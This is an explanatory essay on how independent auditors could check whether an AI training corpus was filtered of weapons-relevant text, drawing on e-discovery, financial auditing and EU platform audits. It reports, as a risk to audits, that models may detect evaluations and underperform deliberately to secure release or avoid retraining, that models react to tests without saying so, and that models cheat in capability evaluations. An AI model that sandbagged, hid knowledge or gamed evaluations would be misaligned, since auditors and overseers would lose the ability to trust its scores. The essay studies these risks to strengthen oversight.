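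Cormack and Grossman consider the comparison unfair because the lawyers could reject documents that the older tool had selected. Without that step, the older tool's recall was 97.2%, but it selected about three-quarters of the collection. They also trained a simpler classifier on 2,000 of the lawyers' decisions and found that it performed about as well as the generative tool. An auditor should therefore not assume that a language model will beat a simpler classifier, and might do better to use both.

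False alarms are the more serious problem for a corpus. Only 28.6% of the documents the generative tool selected were relevant. Together with its recall, this means it wrongly selected about 17% of the irrelevant documents, a rate that would flag about 170 million harmless documents in the invented corpus. A tool built to find weapons-relevant text should do much better, because such text probably stands out more from ordinary web pages than relevant documents do from other files about opioids.

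Cormack and Grossman also cite a 2009 evaluation in which 0.3% to 1.5% of emails were relevant and reviewers using older software achieved precision between 67% and 88%. Rare targets therefore don't always make precision low, but the survivors in the invented corpus are at least 150 times rarer than those relevant emails.

Human reviewers are also an imperfect standard. Grossman and Cormack estimate that if one expert reviewed a whole collection and a second expert graded the results, the first would score about 65% on both recall and precision. A majority vote among three experts might reach 75%. A model that disagrees with an expert on a third of the relevant documents may therefore be no worse than another expert. An audit would still need people to settle doubtful cases, using the same written criteria given to the model.

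US courts have begun to accept such tools. In Schulte v. LinkedIn, decided in July 2026, a federal judge allowed LinkedIn to use Relativity aiR to make the final decisions about which documents were relevant. In *Court greenlights generative AI for document review*, Peck (2026) calls this the first federal decision of its kind. Peck, as a judge in 2012, wrote the first opinion approving an earlier generation of review software.

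The decision is weak evidence that the tool is accurate, because the plaintiffs did not challenge its use. They asked for elusion estimates and error rates, but the court refused to order LinkedIn to disclose them because the plaintiffs had not shown a specific deficiency in its production. Courts ask whether a search was reasonable and proportionate to the case. But an auditor of a corpus has to judge a claim about how much text remains, and needs the kind of figures that LinkedIn was allowed to withhold.

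### A search for illegal images

LAION-5B is a public collection of more than five billion links to images, with captions, that developers used to train image generators. LAION, the German non-profit that compiled it, used software to score how likely each image was to be unsafe. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that he had searched the dataset and still found more than 3,200 suspected images of child sexual abuse.

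Thiel used the unsafe scores to narrow the search, then compared digital fingerprints of the images with databases of known abuse images. He also used a classifier and looked for images similar to the ones he had found. Because possessing such images is a crime, outside organisations with the legal authority to view them confirmed many of the matches.

The suspected images made up about one in 1.8 million entries. A random sample of 100,000 would have had only about a 5% chance of including any of them, so a targeted search was the right choice, but it could not establish the total number. Thiel considered his figure a significant undercount, partly because many links no longer worked, the databases of known images were incomplete and the classifiers were inaccurate. LAION withdrew the dataset and, in August 2024, released a cleaned version with 2,236 links removed using lists from child-protection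 organisations.

The same approach would be harder for weapons-relevant text. Child-protection organisations have spent years building databases of illegal images, and a fingerprint can still match after somebody resizes a picture. No comparable public database of hazardous documents exists, and a paraphrase or translation can preserve dangerous instructions while changing every word. The law on abuse images is also much clearer than any definition of weapons-relevant text. The LAION case is still a good model for documents that experts have already identified, because the searchers could confirm matches through trusted organisations without publishing the material.

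### Combining a sample with a scan

In practice, an auditor would probably divide the work between reading randomly chosen documents and running a targeted search. Suppose the auditor has 10,000 hours, enough to read 300,000 documents, and the developer's filter is better than the one in the invented example.

The experts spend half of their time reading 150,000 random documents and find nothing hazardous. The auditor can then be 95% confident that fewer than about 20,000 hazardous documents remain anywhere in the corpus, provided that the experts would have recognised them. This upper bound is twenty times the limit, but it does not depend on any classifier.

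The experts spend the other half on the 150,000 documents that a full scan ranked as most suspicious. They find 200 hazardous ones, which the developer deletes. For more than 1,000 to remain, the scan and the experts together must have caught less than a sixth of the hazardous documents. Arguing that a search caught at least a sixth of them is much easier than arguing that it caught 98%. The auditor could test the search by adding known hazardous documents to a copy of the corpus before the scan, but a high catch rate would be convincing only if those documents resembled the ones that the developer's filter tends to miss.

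## Testing the trained model as evidence about its data

Besides taking random samples of the text and scanning it, an auditor could test the model trained on it. If the model's output shows extensive knowledge of biological weapons, that is evidence that the text covered them. Financial auditors often make similar indirect checks, called analytical procedures. They estimate what a figure should be, decide how large a difference they can accept, and investigate any larger difference.

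CPA Practice Advisor's *PCAOB Looks to Clarify Auditing Rules on Substantive Analytical Procedures* gives the example of interest on debt. A hypothetical company starts the year owing £10 million at 6%, so the auditor expects an interest expense of £600,000 and decides to accept a difference of up to £20,000. The company has recorded only £540,000. Its finance director says it repaid £2 million halfway through the year, which would account for the £60,000 difference. Under the PCAOB's *AS 2305*, the auditor should ordinarily corroborate this explanation, for example by finding the repayment on the bank's statement.

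The acceptable difference depends mainly on materiality, and the expectation has to be precise enough to reveal a material error. An auditor who knew only that the interest rate was between 4% and 8% would expect interest of anywhere from £400,000 to £800,000, and could miss a very large error.

### The case for testing the model instead

An auditor would expect a model trained on a filtered corpus to do no better than guessing on questions about hazardous subjects. One could argue that testing the model this way should replace inspecting the corpus, because harm comes from what people do with the model, not from text files on a developer's server. On this view, if the model can't help anyone build a weapon, it doesn't matter how many hazardous documents survived filtering. Asking a model a thousand questions is also much easier than reading 3 million documents.

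Testing the model could even find problems that reading the data would miss. The PCAOB recommends analytical procedures for errors that individual records don't reveal. For instance, comparing total salaries with the number of employees may expose unauthorised payments that look normal individually. Similarly, a model might combine ten harmless documents, none of which an expert would flag, into a hazardous fact.

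The argument works only if the test measures the relevant knowledge, the model's answers reflect the knowledge it has, and a low score can only be explained by missing knowledge. Even then, the test may be too imprecise to check a limit of 1,000 documents. In the invented dose-response curve, a model trained on 1,000 surviving documents scored 27% on a test where guessing scores 25%. On a test of 868 questions, luck alone can move a score by 3 points either way, and distinguishing 25% from 27% reliably would take about 5,200 questions. On the same curve, 20,000 surviving documents would produce a score of about 37%, which the 868-question test would easily detect. Such a test might therefore reveal that a filter had failed badly, but it could not confirm that the corpus was within the limit.

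The auditor should also look at each topic separately. If a model scores 25% on five topics and 37% on a sixth, its average is only 27%. The PCAOB similarly advises that monthly comparisons of accounts generally work better than annual ones, because errors in opposite directions can cancel each other out.

### Answering without the question

O'Brien and colleagues took their questions from WMDP-Bio, a public set of 1,273 multiple-choice questions. The set has a serious flaw, because models can often pick the right answer without seeing the question. When the researchers showed three other models only the answer options, the models scored between 50% and 55%, compared with about 25% for random guessing. All three chose the right answer to the same 405 questions, or about 32% of the set. If they had guessed independently, all three would have been right on only about 20. Some of the clues were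 crude, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%.

The researchers removed those 405 questions, which left 868. The table gives the scores of their own models on each part.

| Filter used in training | All 1,273 questions | The 405 removed | The 868 kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 73% | 43% |
| Blocklist throughout | 40% | 49% | 35% |
| Blocklist, with the classifier added in the final phase | 41% | 57% | 34% |

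An auditor who used the full set would have seen filtered models score about 40% and might have concluded that the filters left a lot of proxy material behind. The smaller set is better but still contains clues, because the researchers removed a question only if all three models had guessed it correctly. By subtraction, those models still got between 27% and 34% of the remaining questions right without reading them. The filtered models' scores of 34% and 35% could therefore come largely from skilful guessing, although the three guessing models were larger and probably better at it.

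The other revised test hides the options from the model. A program calculates the probability the model assigns to each answer, adjusts for length, and picks the most probable. This version has only 1,076 questions because some, such as those with the option "both A and C", make no sense when the options are hidden. The filtered models scored about 25%, which supports the view that they were guessing on the other version.

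But the version with the answer options hidden may also miss some real knowledge. Google's Gemma-3 4B beat the unfiltered model by nine points on the 868 multiple-choice questions, but both scored 36% with the options hidden. An auditor should use both versions and should not treat a score of 25% with the options hidden as proof that a model lacks the knowledge.

Neither version includes questions on how to build a weapon, and the questions cover only six areas of biology. A model could have learned something dangerous from a surviving document on another subject without scoring any higher. The auditor can't fix this by writing a question for every surviving document, because that would require finding them all first.

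### The unfiltered twin

A score of 35% is hard to interpret without a comparison. O'Brien and colleagues had an unfiltered model of the same design, which scored 43%, so they could attribute the difference to the filter.

Other companies' models are poor substitutes for such a twin. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a Meta model of similar size, scored 65% on the same 868 questions. Compared with Llama, even the unfiltered model would appear to have lost 21 points to filtering, more than twice the filters' real effect. The unfiltered model scored lower mainly because the researchers had trained it on far less text.

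Auditors will seldom have an unfiltered twin of the model. O'Brien and colleagues could afford one because their models were small, and a $476,000 computing contract covered all their pretraining runs. The developer of a leading model would have to pay for pretraining twice, and then secure the very model it was trying to avoid creating. A pair of smaller models would cost less, but the effect of filtering changes with model size.

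If the developer supplied its own figure for what an unfiltered model would score, the auditor would be relying on the developer to define success. In 2024, the PCAOB's *substantive analytical procedures* project proposed banning a similar practice, which it called "circular auditing", in which auditors base their expectation on the company's own figure. Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Sets Fresh Priorities, Scraps Biden-Era Projects* (2026) reports that the regulator's new leaders dropped nearly all its pending projects in May 2026, so the ban may never take effect. It would still be a good rule for a corpus audit. The auditor should run the tests on both the developer's model and the unfiltered one, and check that the models differ only in their training text.

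### Other explanations for a low score

A filtered model might do badly because the filter removed text that teaches models how to answer multiple-choice questions. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by training a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, after removing any that their blocklist flagged. Both models gained about two points and the gap between them stayed the same, so lack of practice with the format probably didn't cause it.

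A developer can also lower the score without filtering anything. O'Brien and colleagues took models trained on unfiltered text and added a safeguard that disrupts how they process hazardous topics. On the multiple-choice questions, these models scored slightly lower than models trained on filtered text. An auditor who looked only at the scores would have preferred the models trained on all the proxy material. Similarly, the PCAOB considers analytical procedures alone poorly suited to detecting fraud because managers can adjust the accounts until the relationships between figures look right.

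The auditor can partly guard against this by testing the model from the end of pretraining, before the developer added any safeguards. The auditor can also briefly train a copy of the finished model on ordinary encyclopedia text, because such training undid the safeguard without teaching the hazardous material to models whose data had been filtered.

More capable models might also hide what they know. *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns that models that recognise a test might deliberately underperform, either to improve their chances of release or to avoid further training that would change them. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests leading models before release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that several properties that help people to monitor AI systems are weakening. In 96% of runs in one of AISI's tests,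 Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news article.

A model's ability to recognise a test matters to an auditor only if it changes the model's answers, and there is less evidence about that. cheema (2026) discusses Anthropic's own review of the same model in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. The review linked awareness of testing to a concrete choice by the model in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of the effect's size or direction.

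A model can react to a test without mentioning it. In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, researchers trained a model to add a certain kind of note to its code more often when a task looked like a test. When they then suppressed every detected mention of testing in its reasoning, the model still added the notes seven percentage points more often in tests.

None of this shows that a model has ever concealed weapons knowledge, and the small models that O'Brien and colleagues trained almost certainly did not. For the most capable models, though, an auditor can no longer assume that a wrong answer means the model doesn't know the right one. Brief extra training brings out suppressed knowledge and might also bring out concealed knowledge, but nobody should rely on that without testing it.

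### Asking whether a model saw a particular text

An auditor could try to find out whether a model was trained on a given document, instead of testing the model's knowledge. Most methods for this, known as membership inference, rely on the tendency of models to predict text better if they were trained on it. But some text is easy to predict even without training on it, so accurate prediction alone doesn't show that the document was in the training data.

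Researchers often grade these methods by their AUC, the chance that a method ranks a random text from the training data above one from outside it. Random guessing scores 0.5. *EL-MIA* (2025) tested methods for detecting sensitive entities in training data, and on small models they scored between about 0.51 and 0.58. They caught 5–8% of the entities that had been in the training data while wrongly flagging 5% of those that had not.

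Results from 2026 are not much better for pretraining text. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared text that models had already seen partway through training with text they had yet to see. The developers had shuffled the text before training, so the two sets differed only in whether the model had seen them. On models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, no method scored significantly above 0.5. With false alarms held to 1%, the methods caught between 0.6% and 2.5% of the training texts.

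Earlier methods had seemed to work because of badly chosen comparisons. One benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training text and articles from after 2023 as unseen text. Wang and colleagues recount that a simple word-counting program with no access to any model caught 94.7% of the training articles, while wrongly flagging 5% of the unseen ones, because it had learned to tell old articles from new ones.

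*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) matched its texts for wording and, where possible, for date and quality. The best of 18 methods averaged 0.68 overall, but only about 0.6 on pretraining text. Testing became easier as models grew to 13 billion parameters, but was no easier at 32 billion. Deliberately mismatching the texts changed some scores by as much as 0.42, far more than the effect an auditor would be looking for.

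Membership inference works better on the smaller datasets that developers use to adapt a finished model. The method proposed in *Window-based Membership Inference Attacks Against Fine-tuned Large Language Models* (2026) had an average score of 0.826, and on one dataset it identified 19.8% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 1% of the other texts. That accuracy would still be of limited use for a search. If an auditor had a list of 1,000 dangerous documents and the model had trained on 20 of them, the method would flag about four of the 20 and ten of the others. An auditor with access to the training files could search them for the listed documents instead.

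Wang and colleagues note that a stronger method has succeeded on pretraining text, but it requires training many additional models for comparison, which takes a very large amount of compute.

Weak signals could still be useful in combination. Before filtering, the auditor could write 2,000 similar documents that the filter should remove, choose 1,000 at random to plant in the corpus, and keep the rest secret. If the filter worked, the trained model should predict both halves about equally well. A clear difference would show that planted documents had reached the model, even if the developer had shown the auditor a different set of training files. Random selection avoids mismatched texts, but a model might learn so little from documents it saw once that the test would miss a filter failure.

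### Which claims the results support

Testing the model is most useful for the knowledge claim (that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge), but it supports only a narrow version of that claim. A developer could truthfully report that its model, without access to outside text, did no better than guessing on a named set of questions, and that brief further training did not change the result. These findings would fall well short of showing that the model could not help anyone build a weapon.

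For the count claim, a low score is some evidence against a massive failure of the filter, provided the auditor has ruled out suppression and concealment. But it can't distinguish 900 surviving documents from 1,100, so the auditor would still need to examine individual documents, as with any significant risk. *Frontier AI Auditing* similarly argues that even rigorous tests of a model are not enough on their own to evaluate every safety claim.

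Testing the model provides almost no support for the process claim, because the model's score would not change if the developer forgot to filter a batch of children's stories.

The auditor learns more from a high score than from a low one. A high score can refute the knowledge claim directly, as long as the model didn't guess or cheat. Cheating is a real possibility in tests that give models tools and long tasks, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. A high score doesn't refute the count claim, since the model could also have learned from a corpus within the limit. But the auditor should treat the score like the missing £60,000 of interest and search the corpus for an explanation, starting with the topics where the model did best. By then, though, any fix would mean retraining the model.

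## What an auditor could sign, and how far to rely on it

After testing the filter, the files and the model, an auditor has to form an opinion from the evidence. For the invented corpus, that evidence would include a list of hazardous documents, an estimate of how many others remain, records of where the filter ran, and the trained model's test scores.

### Adding up the misstatements

The PCAOB tells auditors to evaluate a company's uncorrected misstatements individually and in combination. For the claim that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents remain, the auditor would start with the documents it found. Suppose a targeted search finds 200. The developer deletes 190 but keeps ten, insisting that they are ordinary history. If the auditor considers that judgment unreasonable, the ten count towards the 1,000.

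The auditor then reads a random sample of the other documents, projects the result to the whole corpus, and adds an allowance for what the sample may have missed by chance. The table shows four hypothetical results.

| Random documents read | Hazardous ones found | Projected total | Upper estimate (95% confidence) | Is the corpus within the limit of 1,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300,000 | 6 | 20,000 | 39,500 | No |
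| 300,000 | 0 | 0 | 10,000 | Unknown |
| 5 million | 3 | 600 | 1,550 | Unknown |
| 5 million | 1 | 200 | 950 | Yes |

Finding six hazardous documents in a sample of 300,000 would show that the training data exceeds the limit, because even the low end of the resulting estimate, about 8,700 documents, is far above it. Even if the sample contained none, as many as 10,000 could remain in the full data, which is also above the limit.

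Finding three hazardous documents in a sample of 5 million gives a best estimate of 600 in the corpus. The ten disputed documents bring the total to 610, which is below even the working limit of 700. But the true number could be more than 1,500, so the auditor can't say the claim is right. If the sample contains only one hazardous document, the upper estimate is 960, including the disputed ones, and the corpus passes. Reading 5 million documents takes about 167,000 hours, however. If the readers miss a third of the hazardous ones, the upper estimate rises to about 1,400 and the corpus no longer passes.

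Failing a bad corpus therefore takes much less work than passing a good one. A sample of 300,000 documents would contain two or more hazardous ones less than 4% of the time if the corpus were exactly at its limit, but about 98% of the time if 20,000 hazardous documents remained in it. An auditor with 10,000 hours could reliably show that the invented developer's corpus is over the limit, but could not show that a better developer's corpus is within it.

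### Levels of assurance and forms of opinion

An auditor who gives reasonable assurance makes a positive statement, such as "in our opinion, the claim is correct in all material respects". Limited assurance requires less work, and the auditor says only that nothing came to its attention to suggest that the claim is wrong.

If a corpus is too large to test thoroughly, an auditor might offer limited assurance as a compromise, reporting only that nothing had come to its attention. But if 20,000 hazardous documents remained and the auditor read 10,000 documents chosen at random from the corpus, it would have an 82% chance of finding none and could truthfully make that report. The IAASB expects even limited assurance to be meaningful to readers, and such a report would not be meaningful for a limit of 1,000 hazardous documents.

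If the auditor has enough evidence and finds no material misstatement, it signs an unmodified opinion, usually called a clean opinion. Otherwise, the type of opinion depends on the problem and how much of the claim it affects.

| Problem | Affects one part of the claim | Affects the claim as a whole |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor finds a material misstatement | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |
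| The auditor cannot get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer of opinion |

An auditor might give a retailer a qualified opinion if its accounts are right except for the stock in one warehouse. If the retailer has invented half its sales, the auditor gives an adverse opinion, meaning that the accounts are wrong. If a fire has destroyed most of the retailer's records, the auditor disclaims, or gives no opinion.

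A disclaimer is easy to misread. A developer could truthfully announce that an independent auditor had examined its corpus and reported no breach of the limit, even if the auditor had been unable to tell whether there was one.

### Three draft opinions

Suppose the developer of the invented corpus has improved its filter, and the auditor has read 300,000 random documents and found nothing hazardous. The developer still claims that it filtered everything, that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents remain, and that the model lacks hazardous knowledge.

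The opinion on the process claim might read:

> In our opinion, the filter the developer describes processed every document in the training files, using the stated keywords, classifier and threshold. We give no opinion on how much hazardous text the filter missed.

Log checks, reruns and planted documents could together support this opinion with reasonable assurance, if the auditor also has evidence that the developer trained the model on these files and no others. If the logs for the 50 million code documents were missing, the auditor could qualify the opinion by excluding those documents.

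The count claim is harder:

> The developer claims that no more than 1,000 hazardous documents remain. We read 300,000 randomly chosen documents and found no hazardous ones. Up to about 10,000 could still remain, so we do not express an opinion on the claim.

This disclaimer is useful because it shows how large the problem could still be. The auditor could give a clean opinion if the developer claimed only that fewer than 10,000 remained, provided the readers would have recognised hazardous text. With the original filter, which left 20,000 in the data, the opinion would almost certainly be adverse.

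For the knowledge claim, the auditor could sign only a narrow statement:

> In our opinion, the model scored within three percentage points of guessing on the 1,000 questions in the appendix when it had no access to outside documents. Brief further training on ordinary text did not raise its score. We give no opinion on whether the model could help somebody build a weapon.

The test results could support the first two sentences. But most readers want to know about the subject of the third, and they may assume that a clean opinion on the test covers it.

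Drafting the opinions this way keeps the developer's claims separate from the auditor's judgment. EU platform audits already use a similar layout. Google's (2025) published report for its app store, Google Play, opens with management's statement on whether the store complied with each rule, and the accountants' report follows.

### Four levels of AI assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes four AI Assurance Levels that specify what an auditor of an AI company should be able to see, which accountants' two levels of assurance do not. The table gives the access to training data at each level and the paper's estimates, from January 2026, of when auditors could offer that level.

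| Level | Length of audit | Information on training data | What the auditor could still miss | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (limited) | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about training | Any deliberate concealment | Available |
| 2 (moderate) | Months | Subsets of the data | Problems outside the sampled areas, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3 (high) | Several years | The data, with cryptographic records of training | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
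| 4 (very high) | Continuous | The data, with tamper-evident logs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for leading AI systems and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. It describes levels 3 and 4 as not yet feasible, and its dates for them assume that significant investment begins soon.

A level 1 auditor could test the model but would have to trust the company about its training data, so it could support only the narrow knowledge claim. Level 2 access to "subsets of the data" looks more promising for the count claim than it sounds, because a random sample of 300,000 documents is only 0.03% of the invented corpus. But the auditor has to draw the sample itself. It also has to know that the files are complete and that the model was trained on them, which would require the kind of records that appear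 at level 3. Scanning every document instead of a sample would require the same records.

Level 2 auditors also assume that the company is not actively deceiving them. A level 2 audit of a corpus would therefore not provide reasonable assurance, which has to cover deception.

The paper roughly estimates that a level 2 audit would cost $1 million or more, and that levels 3 and 4 would cost several million dollars a year. If an auditor spent the whole $1 million on experts at $50 an hour, the experts could read about 600,000 documents, but no money would be left for the rest of the audit. If they found nothing hazardous, the auditor could rule out there being about 5,000 or more survivors, and 5,000 is five times the invented limit.

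Under the proposal, an audit's conclusions would lapse when the conditions behind them change. An opinion on a corpus should last longer than one on a chatbot that the company updates every week, because the text a model trained on does not change afterwards. The opinion on the corpus would lapse if the developer trained the model further on new text.

Some assessments had already reached level 1 when the paper came out. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) tested a different process on two ordinary systems, a private company's tool for tagging documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing. They interviewed the people involved, graded the systems against a list of good practices, and wrote reports using a template partly adapted from accounting. Six experts then gave their views, and the early results were encouraging. But neither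 trial involved estimating the number of rare documents in a very large collection, which is the hardest part of auditing a corpus.

### Who should do the testing

Lam and colleagues, who have audited hiring software under a New York City law on bias, distinguish two ways to audit an algorithm. In a direct assessment, the auditor runs the tests. In an indirect verification, the company runs them and the auditor checks the quality of the work. Lam and colleagues base their own procedures on indirect verification, which is more efficient for companies that already have internal auditors. They argue that it may also make the auditor more impartial, since people who run a test are poorly placed to judge whether they ran it well.

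That argument is reasonable for the process claim, where an auditor can check the developer's logs and repeat some of its work. It is weaker for the count claim, because the developer would choose the test documents, the readers and perhaps the definition of "hazardous", and an auditor who reviewed only the resulting report could miss a bias in any of them. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that direct assessment may protect better against rubber-stamping. For the count claim, the auditor should draw its own random sample and hire its own readers, then have a second firm check the work if impartiality is a concern.

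### What auditors of online platforms have concluded

The EU's Digital Services Act provides some evidence of how such audits turn out. It requires the largest online platforms and search engines to hire an independent auditor every year. According to DSA Observatory's *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (2025), 19 providers published their first audit reports at the end of 2024.

For each obligation, the auditor's conclusion is positive, positive with comments, or negative. The figures below come from KPMG's *Analysis of the 2024/2025 Digital Services Act audit reports* (2026). KPMG carries out some of these audits.

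| | 2024 reports | 2025 reports |
|---|---|---|
| Positive conclusions on individual obligations | 72% | 79% |
| Positive with comments | 17% | 15% |
| Negative | 11% | 6% |
| Negative overall opinions | 84% | 83% |

Auditors were satisfied with most of what they checked, yet 19 of the 23 services in the 2025 reports received a negative overall opinion. This is mostly because the European Commission has auditors give a negative overall opinion if even one of their conclusions is negative. A platform with 30 obligations and an independent 6% chance of failing each one would have an 84% chance of receiving a negative overall opinion.

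A strict rule prevents a company from offsetting a serious failure with many small successes. But if nearly everyone fails, readers learn little from a failure. Three separate opinions on a corpus would be more informative than a combined one, which would be negative whether the developer had missed 20,000 hazardous documents or forgotten to filter a batch of children's stories.

Even the counts of failures differ. Compact's *From regulation to reality* counts 18 of the 19 first-year reports as negative, including those with qualified opinions, whereas KPMG's figure of 84% corresponds to 16.

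### When auditors decline to conclude

KPMG's percentages for individual obligations exclude cases where the auditor could not reach a conclusion. Such cases were rare or absent for most services in 2025, but made up 17% to 20% of conclusions for each of Facebook, Instagram and the online retailer Zalando. Zalando's auditor cited insufficient evidence. For Facebook and Instagram, the main reason was that the Commission was already investigating them, and the auditor gave no overall opinion on either.

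Albert (2025), in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, traces this practice to guidance from an industry group of large audit firms. The group advised that, in many cases, auditors should not reach a conclusion on an obligation the Commission was investigating, because the Commission might have evidence they had not seen. In the first year, the auditors of AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok disclaimed an opinion on the central duties to assess and reduce risks. Albert suspects the auditors were also worried about liability if the Commission later contradicted them.

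FTI Consulting, the first auditor of X (formerly Twitter), did not follow this guidance. It gave negative conclusions on duties that the Commission was investigating, partly because X had not properly assessed how its recommendation system affected risks. X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations and hired another firm, BDO, for the following year. BDO gave no conclusion on the matters under investigation.

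According to KPMG's analysis, X received no negative conclusions on individual obligations in 2025, but BDO still gave it a negative overall opinion because of the number of investigations. The same circumstance had led the auditor of Facebook and Instagram to give no overall opinion. Readers of a corpus audit would need rules that prevent this inconsistency, since "the developer is over the limit" and "we could not tell" call for different responses.

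Auditors do sometimes maintain a negative finding when a company objects. At the start of December, while the 2026 reports were still coming out, Scott and Jahangir (2026) noted in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports* that FTI had rated Pornhub non-compliant on protecting minors for the second time in a row. FTI rejected the company's argument against checking the age of every visitor.

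### How closely platform auditors looked

How far a reader can rely on an auditor's conclusion depends on the work behind it, and researchers have found that work uneven. Albert reviewed all 19 of the first reports and found that, for the duties to assess and reduce risks, auditors mostly checked whether the right procedures and paperwork existed. *Beyond the Checkbox* (Solarova, Mesarčík and colleagues, 2026) compared the first audits of YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and found inconsistent methods and little technical depth in the auditors' examination of AI-powered systems.

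They also warn auditors against relying on what a system reports about itself. They cite earlier research in which TikTok gave "You commented on similar videos" as the reason for recommending 34% of the videos it showed to accounts that had never posted a comment. An auditor who used such explanations to judge TikTok's transparency would have relied on false evidence. A filter's log could mislead an auditor of a corpus in the same way, which is a good reason to rerun the filter.

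Solarova and colleagues object more broadly that auditors developed their methods for fairly static systems, such as ledgers, whereas a recommendation system changes with its users. This objection is weaker for a corpus, because training files stay the same while the auditor examines them.

The European Commission added ChatGPT to its list of very large search engines in August 2026 (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*), which makes OpenAI subject to EU audits. Under the Commission's timetable, the first audited period starts four months after a company receives notice, and the auditor has a year from then to finish the report, so the first report on ChatGPT should be due around the end of 2027. It will cover OpenAI's duties as a search engine provider. An auditor might ask about training-data filters as a way to reduce risk, but the audit rules do not require a count of what the filters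 missed.

### The Illinois audit requirement

Illinois has gone further than other US states by requiring annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. The requirement is part of the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed in July 2026. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*, it applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, and California and New York have no similar requirement. The Illinois attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

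The audits start on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that the auditor must check whether the developer complied with the Act and assess its internal controls for compliance. The auditor needs demonstrated technical expertise in AI safety. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* adds that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer must publish a high-level summary within 30 days of receiving the report.

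The Act does not appear to single out training data, but it could still apply to a filter indirectly. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* summarises the bill as requiring large developers to write, publish and implement a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. If a developer promised in its framework to filter weapons-relevant text, an auditor would presumably have to check that it did.

This audit would cover the process claim. It would cover the count claim only if the developer had also promised a limit. A developer that wanted an easy audit could leave out the limit or not mention filtering at all, so auditing only what companies promise could give them a reason to say even less about their filters.

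The Act also requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards. These standards cover how to plan an audit, gather evidence and report the result, but they do not define weapons-relevant text or set a limit on how much of it is acceptable.

### Error, fraud and managing to the limit

Auditors call an unintentional misstatement an error and an intentional one fraud. The PCAOB says intent can make even a small misstatement material. Intent also changes how far the auditor can trust everything else.

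Suppose an auditor finds that 200 hazardous documents skipped the filter because of a programming mistake. The auditor can work out which other documents the mistake affected and add them to the total. If an engineer instead edited the log to hide the same 200 documents, the auditor can no longer rely on the log for the other billion documents. Extrapolating from the 200 would not help, because someone who can falsify one record can probably falsify others and will choose them carefully.

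Deception also makes the sampling calculations unreliable. If the developer has removed the worst documents from the auditor's copy of the training files, the auditor will not find them by drawing a larger sample from that copy.

Less serious manipulation is probably more likely. A developer can aim just below the limit or, if it knows the auditor's methods, choose what to delete based on them. Suppose 20,000 hazardous documents remain, and the auditor's classifier can recognise 2,000 of them. If the developer obtains the classifier beforehand and deletes those 2,000, the auditor's scan will find nothing, although 18,000 remain. The developer has not lied, and the corpus is slightly safer than before, but the scan is now worthless as evidence.

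The best response is to keep the tests secret, even though the limit is public. The developer should also record a digital fingerprint of its training files before the auditor chooses a sample, when it can't yet know which documents it would need to clean up. The auditor can then use the fingerprint to confirm that nobody has changed the files.

The PCAOB's list of warning signs for fraud needs little adaptation for a corpus. An auditor should become more suspicious if:

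- electronic records that the developer's own policy says it keeps are missing
- staff cannot show who tested and approved a change to the filter
- the estimate of surviving text falls sharply just before the deadline, without a good explanation
- the developer refuses to let the auditor run its own software on the files or talk to the engineers
- managers press the auditor to finish before a product launch

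All of these can have innocent causes, and an AI company has legitimate reasons to restrict access to its data. But the PCAOB notes that an auditor who is refused access may have to qualify or disclaim its opinion. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without adequate justification. It also suggests protected channels and rewards for whistleblowers. These could be especially valuable when auditing a corpus, because an employee may know about an unfiltered batch that sampling would miss.

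### The record of financial auditors

Financial auditors often fall short despite their rules, training and long experience. The PCAOB's inspectors reported that auditors had not gathered enough evidence to support their opinions in 39% of the audits reviewed in 2024 and 46% in 2023. The inspectors choose many audits because they look risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower. A poorly supported opinion can also turn out to be right. Still, the first auditors of a training corpus would lack the familiar rules and familiar kinds of records that these auditors had.

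Some audits have failed badly. EY approved the accounts of Wirecard, a German payments company, for years before Wirecard admitted in 2020 that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Albert points out that the UK regulator fined BDO, the firm that X hired, £6.5 million in 2025 for faking audit evidence over several years. That case did not involve X.

Critics often blame audit failures on the fact that companies choose and pay their own auditors. In 2000, the year before Enron collapsed, the energy company paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and about $27 million for other work. If failing a client means losing it, even an honest auditor has a reason to resolve doubtful cases in the client's favour, and a corpus audit would have many doubtful cases.

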